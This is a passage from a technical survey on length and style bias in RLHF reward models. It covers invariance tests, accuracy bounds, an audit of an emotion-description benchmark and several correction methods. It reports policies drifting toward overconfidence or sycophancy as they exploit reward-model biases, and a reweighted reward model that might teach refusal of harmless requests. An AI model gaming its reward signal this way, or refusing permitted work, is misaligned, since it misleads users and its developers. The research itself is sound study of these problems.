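| Winner has the better content, when the winner is shorter | 80 | 87 |

If an evaluator scored only content, its scores in the first dataset would be independent of length once we know which response won, but not overall. In the second, text-first dataset, its scores would be independent of length overall, but not once we know which response won. Content and length are negatively related among the winners in that dataset, so a developer who penalised this relation would push the evaluator away from scoring content alone.

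Veitch and colleagues found the same mismatch in experiments with BERT. One task was to predict from a product review whether the product was tagged as clothing, with the review's sentiment as the nuisance. The product's category influences what people write, so the label comes first. Requiring overall independence made the model more sensitive than ordinary training did to swapping positive and negative adjectives. On MultiNLI, where the label also came first, requiring independence given the label greatly improved accuracy on the group of examples where the model did worst, while requiring overall independence gave no improvement.

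Passing the right test still doesn't prove invariance, which must hold for each text, because the test only checks averages over many texts. The framework also assumes that the part of the text not influenced by the nuisance is statistically independent of it, at least before any selection. This assumption fails if completeness causes length. In the example with 80% and 75%, an evaluator that scored only completeness would fail both tests, and either requirement would remove credit for completeness. The researchers acknowledge that their procedure discards more information than necessary when a common cause links the two.

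An invariant predictor may also predict poorly. In one of their examples, an enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer, more detailed review, which other shoppers find more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the extra detail, even if detail is helpful in every dataset.

### How much accuracy independence costs

In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) calculate the smallest loss of accuracy that overall independence can cause. They study predictors that must not depend on a person's group, such as gender, but the mathematics also applies to length.

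Suppose Response A is longer in 100 of 200 pairs and wins 70 of those. Response B is longer in the other 100, and A wins 30 of those. An evaluator that identified every winner from the full text would choose A 70 times in the first group and 30 times in the second, so its choices would depend on length. An evaluator whose choices are independent of length has to choose A equally often in both groups. If it chooses A 50 times in each, it misses at least 20 of A's wins in the first group and wrongly gives A at least 20 wins in the second. That makes at least 40 errors in 200 pairs, or at most 80% accuracy. No other equal split does better. For example, an evaluator that chooses A 70 times in both groups could avoid errors in the first group but would make at least 40 in the second.

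In general, if $E_0$ and $E_1$ are the error rates in the two groups and $p_0$ and $p_1$ the rates at which A wins, then

$$E_0+E_1\ge|p_0-p_1|.$$

The proof uses only the fact that a predictor's error rate in a group is at least the difference between how often it chooses A and how often A wins there. If the evaluator chooses A at rates that differ by $d$ between the groups, the bound falls to $|p_0-p_1|-d$. An evaluator that chooses A 60 times in one group and 40 times in the other could be up to 90% accurate.

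Whether the lost accuracy matters depends on why style and content are entangled. If annotators just liked long answers, the evaluator only gets worse at reproducing their bias. If the longer response really was better in 70% of pairs, the evaluator makes 40 real mistakes. Requiring independence given the winner doesn't force any errors, because an evaluator that always picks the winner satisfies it.

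Actual training can add more error than the bound requires, with little gain in independence. Zhao and Gordon used an adversary to hide gender from a network that predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. At a strong setting, the gap between the rates at which it predicted high incomes for men and women fell from 18.9 to 3.2 percentage points, and the overall error rose from 15.7% to 16.6%. A setting ten times stronger raised the error to 20.1% but reduced the gap only to 2.8 points.

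### An audit of emotion descriptions

A 2026 audit applied several of these methods to one preference benchmark and got a content score no better than chance. The benchmark comes from *EmoPrefer* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Annotators watch a video of a person and choose which of two AI-written descriptions better matches the person's emotional state, so a judge should need the video to predict their choices.

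Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, tested whether it does, using a larger second version of the dataset. It had 2,096 pairs, each labelled by one annotator. Removing ties left 1,625. Seven AI systems, called generators, wrote the descriptions, and the two in a pair always came from different generators.

Their blinded model was a logistic regression with 18 inputs, four measuring the descriptions' lengths and 14 indicating which generator wrote each one. It received no text, video or audio. They compared it with trained judges that had 7 billion parameters. Some of these judges received only the text, and others also received video frames and sound. The scores are weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for the two answer positions. Random guessing scores about 50.

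| Predictor | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | Pairs where the label contradicts the generators' win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Generator only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and generator | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Trained judge, text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Trained judge, 12 frames and audio | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Trained judge, 8 frames, reasons before answering | 59.7 | 58.9 | 41.5 |

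The blinded model does about as well as the trained judges, and most of its score comes from generator identity. Shuffling the identities and retraining the generator-only model lowered that model's score from 65.5 to 47.3. Swapping the two identities at test time changed 45% of the combined model's decisions, while swapping the lengths changed 32%.

The judges never received the generators' names, but a simple classifier based on word frequencies could identify a description's generator from the text with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The generators' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, and always choosing the description from the generator with the higher rate matched the annotator in 66% of pairs. In the other 552 pairs, shown in the last column, the trained judges scored between 20 and 42. Those that answered directly chose the higher-rate generator's description in 69–80%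 of these pairs, and the one that reasoned first did so in 59%.

The low scores in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because the labels determine which pairs belong there. Suppose the generator with the higher win rate always wrote the better description, and annotators sometimes made mistakes. The column would then contain only mislabeled pairs, and a perfect judge would score 0. The best audio-visual judge scored 31.2 on these pairs and the text judge scored 20.4, yet their overall scores were almost the same, so the audio-visual judge must have lost nearly as much on the remaining pairs as it gained on these.

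Giving the judge 12 video frames and audio made no detectable difference to its accuracy on pairs of similar length. Of 310 such pairs, only the text judge was right on 38, and only the judge with video and audio was right on 37. A sample of this size could still miss a difference of about 5 points.

Lian, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MER 2026*, by contrast, conclude from similar results that people's preferences are strongly related to what the video contains. They organised a competition on this task and tested models that had not been trained for it on 379 new pairs, keeping only those on which annotators reached a consensus. The best model, which processes both video and sound, scored 78.7. But a model without sound was right on only four fewer pairs, and they report no text-only judge, which would show what the video adds. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, the best of the competition's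 models scored 64.3 on the public pairs without training on them. It too sided with the usual winner in 64% of the contradicting pairs.

### Rival readings of a score at chance

Yang and colleagues adapted ODIN's separate heads and correlation penalty to look for content beyond length and generator. They trained a content head with a penalty for correlation between its score and either the length of a description or its generator's win rate. For the text model, both correlations fell below 0.1.

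| Content head | All pairs | Pairs where the label contradicts the generators' win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no penalty | 61.3 | 26.6 |
| Text, with penalty | 50.5 | 52.9 |
| Audio-visual, no penalty | 58.2 | 32.7 |
| Audio-visual, with penalty | 46.2 | 58.4 |

The text content head scores 50.5, with a confidence interval from 48.0 to 52.8, so it is indistinguishable from guessing. The audio-visual head tends to favor the usual winner's opponent, which explains why it does better on the contradicting pairs and worse overall.

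The labels may contain little information about content. Annotators may have preferred certain generators' ways of writing and otherwise chosen mostly at random. This would explain why a model without the text matches the trained judges, and why video doesn't help those judges. The annotators for the first version of the dataset agreed on 69% of pairs, excluding ties. If their errors were independent, each would match a common answer about 81% of the time, so their choices weren't mostly random. But they could have been agreeing about style rather than emotion.

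The penalty may instead have removed content along with style. A generator that recognises emotions more accurately will win more often, and its writing habits will accompany that accuracy in every pair. The win rate used in the penalty would then partly measure accuracy, so penalising a head for correlating with the win rate would also penalise it for rewarding accuracy. The researchers note that the penalty may remove real quality that varies with style.

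Despite the 99.5% figure, the generators may differ in content as well as style. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers can still tell which model wrote a text after another model has paraphrased, translated or summarised it. Models therefore differ in what they mention as well as in how they phrase it. In emotion descriptions, one generator might report facial expressions that another misses.

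The correlation between win rate and label doesn't by itself explain a fall in accuracy to chance. If choosing the usual winner is right 66% of the time, and the usual winner appears equally often in each position, Zhao and Gordon's bound still allows 84% accuracy for an evaluator that ignores win rates completely. But to reach 84%, the evaluator would have to tell which of two descriptions is better for the particular video, and these models may not have been able to do that.

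The text content head never received the video, so it could not check a description against it. Once the head could no longer use how well each generator usually did, its score would likely be near 50 even if every label were correct. The audio-visual head did receive the video, but even without the penalty it scored only 50.6 on pairs of similar length, compared with 65.3 for the trained judge that saw the same frames and both descriptions together. With about 1,300 training pairs per run, it may not have learned to compare a description with a face.

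The audit shows that a judge can reach current scores on this benchmark without checking the video. The 50.5 result adds little evidence about whether the labels contain information about content. The first reading seems a plausible explanation for much of the data, but these experiments can't distinguish it from the second.

### Data that could decide

The most useful addition would be pairs in which one generator wrote both descriptions of the same video, at similar length. Neither version of the dataset has any. The generator's identity and win rate would then cancel out, so no penalty would be needed. Several annotators should label each pair independently:

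- If they agree no more than chance predicts, people see little difference in content between such descriptions.
- If they agree well and a judge with the video beats one without it, the labels contain content that a model can use.
- If they agree well but the judges stay at chance, either the judges can't read the content or the annotators share a taste for some remaining feature of style.

To detect a judge with a true accuracy of 55%, a developer would need roughly 800 such pairs.

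A second experiment could settle whether the annotators' agreement comes from the video. The developer would show new annotators the same two descriptions with an unrelated video. If they still preferred the same description about as often, the original choices probably had little to do with the emotion on screen, but if the preference disappeared, the video mattered. This is the human counterpart of Mao and colleagues' test with swapped prompts.

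Same-generator pairs can't show why some generators usually win. To find out, annotators could check individual claims against the video, such as whether the person frowns or raises their voice, without seeing the full descriptions. If the generators that win most often also made the most accurate claims, generator identity would partly reflect content, and penalising it would have removed useful information. If all the generators were equally accurate, their writing would be the more likely cause.

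Yang and colleagues recommend keeping pairs from different generators but balancing them, so that each generator in a given pairing wins equally often. They also recommend controlling length more strictly and collecting labels from several annotators. Balancing would stop a judge from scoring well by recognising the generator. But it would also hide any real difference in accuracy between generators, so a developer who wants to rank them would need a separate, unbalanced sample.

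## Whether the corrected evaluator holds up when a model is trained against it

A corrected evaluator can pass every test on fixed responses and still steer training in the wrong direction. Developers estimate a correction on responses they already have, but training then moves the policy toward high-scoring responses, where length, tone and accuracy may be related differently. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies and names one result of this mismatch, in which a correction makes the evaluator rely less on one nuisance feature and training shifts the policy toward a correlated one.

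### Trading length for overconfidence

Their analysis starts from the policy that RLHF would produce if training fully succeeded:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Training multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward.

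Suppose three numbers describe a response: its length, how confident it sounds and how accurate it is. Under the starting policy, each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Longer responses contain more hedges, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Longer responses are also more accurate, so length and accuracy have a correlation of 0.4. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. The evaluator gives a credit of 1 for length, 0.5 for confidence and 1 for accuracy. With $\beta=1$, each credit raises the average of its own feature by the amount of the credit, and shifts the average of each other feature by that amount times the correlation between the two features.

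| Policy | Length | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained with the length bias | 1.15 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Trained after its removal | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

While the evaluator rewards length, the extra hedges in longer answers cancel out the reward for sounding confident. Once the length reward is removed, confidence rises by 0.5 and accuracy falls by 0.4, even though the reward for confidence stays at 0.5. A developer who checked the corrected evaluator on fixed responses would find that only the length reward had changed.

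Lamparth and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real training runs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
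| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 = guessing) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (%) | 56 | 41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage. Without the length penalty, stated confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, which means the penalty caused the changes. Fein and colleagues had already found that reward models give hedged answers lower scores, so a policy that drops hedges gets a higher score as well as a smaller length penalty.

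It is less clear that the shift toward confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers leave less room for reasoning, which could lower accuracy by itself. The researchers also set the size of the penalty in advance instead of estimating it from the reward model's length bias. Skywork-Llama-8B already gives lower scores to padded solutions, so some of the loss may come from overcorrection.

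Length is related to sycophancy too. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal conflict they described. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although it didn't change significantly in the GRPO runs.

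### Outcomes that fixed data cannot distinguish

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They check whether the true reward rose or fell, and whether the average of any other nuisance feature changed. The table shows this classification for the example above, with accuracy as the true reward and four starting policies.

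| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.4 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | +0.5 | −0.4 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | Overcorrection |

If the true reward stays the same, they call the outcome neutral substitution when another nuisance changes and a silent non-operation when none does. They use audit-distribution sensitivity to mean that the outcome changes when the developer estimates the correction on different data, such as human labels instead of an AI judge's.

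All four rows use the same reward and correction. They differ only in the starting policy, and a benchmark of fixed responses contains no information about that policy. The paper's main theorem generalizes this idea. No measure computed on fixed data from the original scores, corrected scores and features can distinguish the four outcomes, even if it also uses the true rewards, which developers rarely know. This includes accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench.

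The proof assumes that training reaches the exact optimum for a fixed $\beta$ and that rewards and features are bounded. Each feature must also be able to vary while the others stay fixed, and none may duplicate the rest. The fixed responses must come from somewhere other than the starting policy. If a developer samples them from the starting policy, they can use the formula for $\pi^*$ to reweight them into a forecast of the trained policy. With strong training, though, the forecast depends on responses that rarely appear in the sample.

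Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the rewards, which affects training even when the starting policy is fixed. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$. A correction can change this scale, so the researchers recommend reporting it before and after.

The definition of substitution is broad enough to count any change in another nuisance feature, even a decrease, so a policy that wrote fewer lists after a length correction would count as contaminated. In the worked example, confidence would still rise by 0.5, from −0.5 back to its starting level of 0, if the evaluator gave no credit for it. This objection doesn't apply to the GRPO result, because stated confidence rose above its starting level.

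A companion theorem shows that measuring both changes on the trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The developer still has to list the nuisance features and measure true quality, and the policy may have come to rely on a feature that isn't on the list. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with starting policies from at least two model families.

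### Published corrections under selection

Best-of-N selection samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it can substitute for training while using less compute. Lamparth and colleagues used it on five reward models to retest the method that fits a curve relating reward to length and subtracts it. As Fein's group had found, the correction almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length across all chat prompts. Within individual chat prompts, however, the four newer reward models scored shorter responses higher after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On school mathematics, all five scored longer responses higher after the correction.

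The effect on quality was mixed. On chat prompts, the length-adjusted win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others. Mathematics accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. Fein's method of deleting a direction did better, with gains for four of the five reward models.

The researchers also surveyed 30 published papers on correcting biases in preference learning. Counting these retests, five had at least one setting in which true quality fell. Another twelve reported better policies but didn't track the other nuisance features, and the remaining thirteen didn't measure the effect on a policy's quality. None measured how confident a trained policy sounded.

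### Recombining existing responses

A developer can also leave each response intact and choose comparisons in which the nuisance no longer predicts the winner. *RRM* does this by recombining prompts and responses. It takes a prompt's own two responses and borrows four more from two other prompts, then labels the pairs by rule:

- Between the prompt's own two responses, the original label stands.
- The prompt's own response beats a borrowed one, even if annotators had rejected it.
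- Two borrowed responses tie.

This method adds eight pairs with a winner and six ties for each original pair. In the eight, originally chosen and rejected responses appear equally often among the winners and among the losers, so winners are not longer than losers on average. The researchers then keep only pairs on which an ordinary reward model's probability is off by at least 0.2.

The method requires no list of nuisance features and no rewriting. It requires a record of which prompt each response answers, and it treats a response written for another prompt as worse. This defines content as relevance to the prompt, so the method can remove credit for correctness, as subtracting Mao's prompt-free score can. A false statement and a true one tie if both were written for other prompts. A wrong answer to the given prompt ranks above a correct answer to a different one. A harmful answer also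 ranks above a generic refusal written for another prompt, although the refusal may be the better response. The method doesn't remove sycophancy, because agreement with a user depends on the prompt.

Recombination raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on difficult chat comparisons, from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers suggest that superficial features matter less in mathematics and code. That could explain why reasoning accuracy didn't improve, but a loss of credit for general correctness would better explain why it fell.

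The advantage persisted when the reward models chose among 64 responses. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, while average length fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters.

### Changing one aspect of the content

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduces Crome, which uses a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) to rewrite responses. The language model first lists the attributes that determine quality for a question, such as factual accuracy, then improves or worsens one of them in an existing response. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

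A rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer. Crome therefore shows the same two responses under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, using the loss

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward. The loss is smallest when $\Delta=0$. A preference for length can't satisfy both labels, because the difference in length is the same under both questions. As with the recombined pairs, however, the tie also discourages credit for facts that are true whatever the question.

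Crome uses a language model's knowledge of quality in place of knowledge of the nuisance. The researchers also tried labeling a response and its paraphrase as a tie, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. In another variant, they rewrote the rejected response to match the chosen one's content, though the match was imperfect. This variant did best on reworded inputs, while the variant with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

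Pairs that differ in content give the evaluator new evidence about quality, which removing information can't do. In the worked example, raising the credit for accuracy from 1 to 1.4 after the correction would bring the policy's accuracy back to 1.4. Its confidence would stay at 0.5, which is still higher than it was under the biased reward.

### Changing the length of a response

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) varied length and content separately in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They took about 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer. They then had GPT-4o-mini write variants that changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by deleting filler, and variants that changed the content but kept the length, for example by replacing a fact.

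The researchers call a pair of answers length-biased if more than half of the changes in length reverse a reference reward model's choice. By this test, 47% of the pairs were biased. If the reference model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but prefers B once A is shortened to B's length, the researchers train a new reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also train it to prefer original answers to versions of the same length with worse content.

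The method requires the developer to name length as the nuisance and assumes that length can change without changing the content. If answer A is longer than answer B because it is more complete, A can't be cut to B's length without leaving something out. B may then deserve to beat the shortened A and still be worse than the original. A classifier checked whether the rewrites preserved the meaning, but it rejected only about 1% of all variants. The method also assumes that a preference between two answers of equal length reflects content, although the answers could still differ in tone or formatting.

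Kim and colleagues then tested pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter response. The original reward model agreed with people 24.9% of the time and the retrained one 49.3%. Retraining had largely removed the bias toward length, but a model that used neither length nor content would also score about 50%. On the first version of RewardBench, the retrained model's average accuracy was 50.6%, again close to guessing, and accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%.

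Even so, a policy trained against this reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for a policy trained against the original, and it wrote answers about half as long. A reward model near chance seems unlikely to have taught the policy that much about content, so the shorter answers may account for much of the gain.

Both rewriting methods require someone to decide in advance what to vary. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose features that might explain a reward model's choice. It then adds each proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The proposal counts as supported if both rewards move as predicted. For one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's.

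The researchers then select features that seem unrelated to quality and add them to rejected responses for retraining. Someone still has to judge which features are unrelated, and adding them must not change the quality of the response. Because the features are added only to rejected responses, the reward model could also learn to penalise them.

### Reweighting pairs by their effect on a benchmark

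Wang and colleagues, whose reweighting raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons by 14.2 points, don't rewrite or recombine anything. To estimate each training pair's effect on the easy, normal and hard losses, they sample many slightly altered copies of the trained model that still fit the training data, and compute the susceptibility

$$\chi_{ij}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_i,\;\ell_j-L\big].$$

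Here $\phi_i$ is the loss on benchmark group $i$, $\ell_j$ the loss on training pair $j$ and $L$ the average training loss. If copies that do well on a pair also tend to do well on hard comparisons, more weight on that pair should improve hard accuracy. The researchers set a target that raised the easy loss and lowered the other two, then solved for the smallest changes in weight to reach it. About 5% of the weights came out negative, so they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs. The theory covers only small changes in weight, so the evidence that such large ones work is empirical.

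This method uses a benchmark in which other people have already separated style from correctness, instead of a blinded view. The text stays intact, but the weights can still remove content. Accuracy on easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2% for harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, where the good response is usually a full answer and the bad one a short refusal.

The researchers traced most of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to an answer at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall, and the method had swapped the labels of 27% of them. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the loss in accuracy on easy comparisons from 44.1 points to 13.3 while preserving the gain on hard ones. A policy trained against the unrepaired reward model might have learned to refuse harmless requests.

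A target with separate goals for five types of prompt almost eliminated this problem, with a loss of 1.7 points. The overall gain on hard comparisons was 10.2 points, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target.

Computing the susceptibilities for the 9-billion-parameter model took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs. The weights can be reused within a model family. With the simpler target, these weights raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 for a larger one, but by only 2.8 for a Llama model.

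### Which comparisons are like for like

| Comparison | Result | Main differences besides the method |
|---|---|---|
| *RRM* and ODIN: length-adjusted win rate of trained policies | 52.5% and 48.3% | None of note; same starting model and policy training |
| Crome and recombined pairs: RewardBench accuracy | 87.8% and 82.5% | Same original data and base model, but Crome also learns from Gemini's rewrites |
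| Kim and colleagues and ODIN: length-adjusted win rate of trained policies | 37.2% and 12.2% | Same base model, but Kim's method adds 412,000 pairs built with GPT-4o-mini |
| Wang and colleagues and SteerRM: gain on RM-Bench's hard comparisons | 14.2 and up to 13.2 points | Different reward models; SteerRM needs no retraining |

Only the comparison in the top row comes close to separating the effect of removal from that of controlled variation. Recombination has the higher win rate, but ODIN scores slightly better on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation (8.39 against 8.31 out of 10). The advantage of keeping the text intact is therefore small in the fairest comparison.

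Crome's larger gain may come partly from information about good answers in Gemini's rewrites. When the researchers used a weaker open model for the rewrites, Crome's lead over recombination shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. For both figures in the last row, the researchers used RM-Bench to design the correction and to test it. When SteerRM's developers chose features from separate examples, its best gain was 10.3 points.

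The policies in the top row also faced a fairly mild test. The researchers sampled responses from the starting model, had the reward model pick the best and worst, and trained the policy on those fixed pairs, so the policy couldn't keep generating new responses and be trained toward whatever the reward model overvalued. Kim's team did allow this by using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the reward model scores new outputs throughout training. They report win rates and length, so it is unclear whether the shorter answers also became overconfident.
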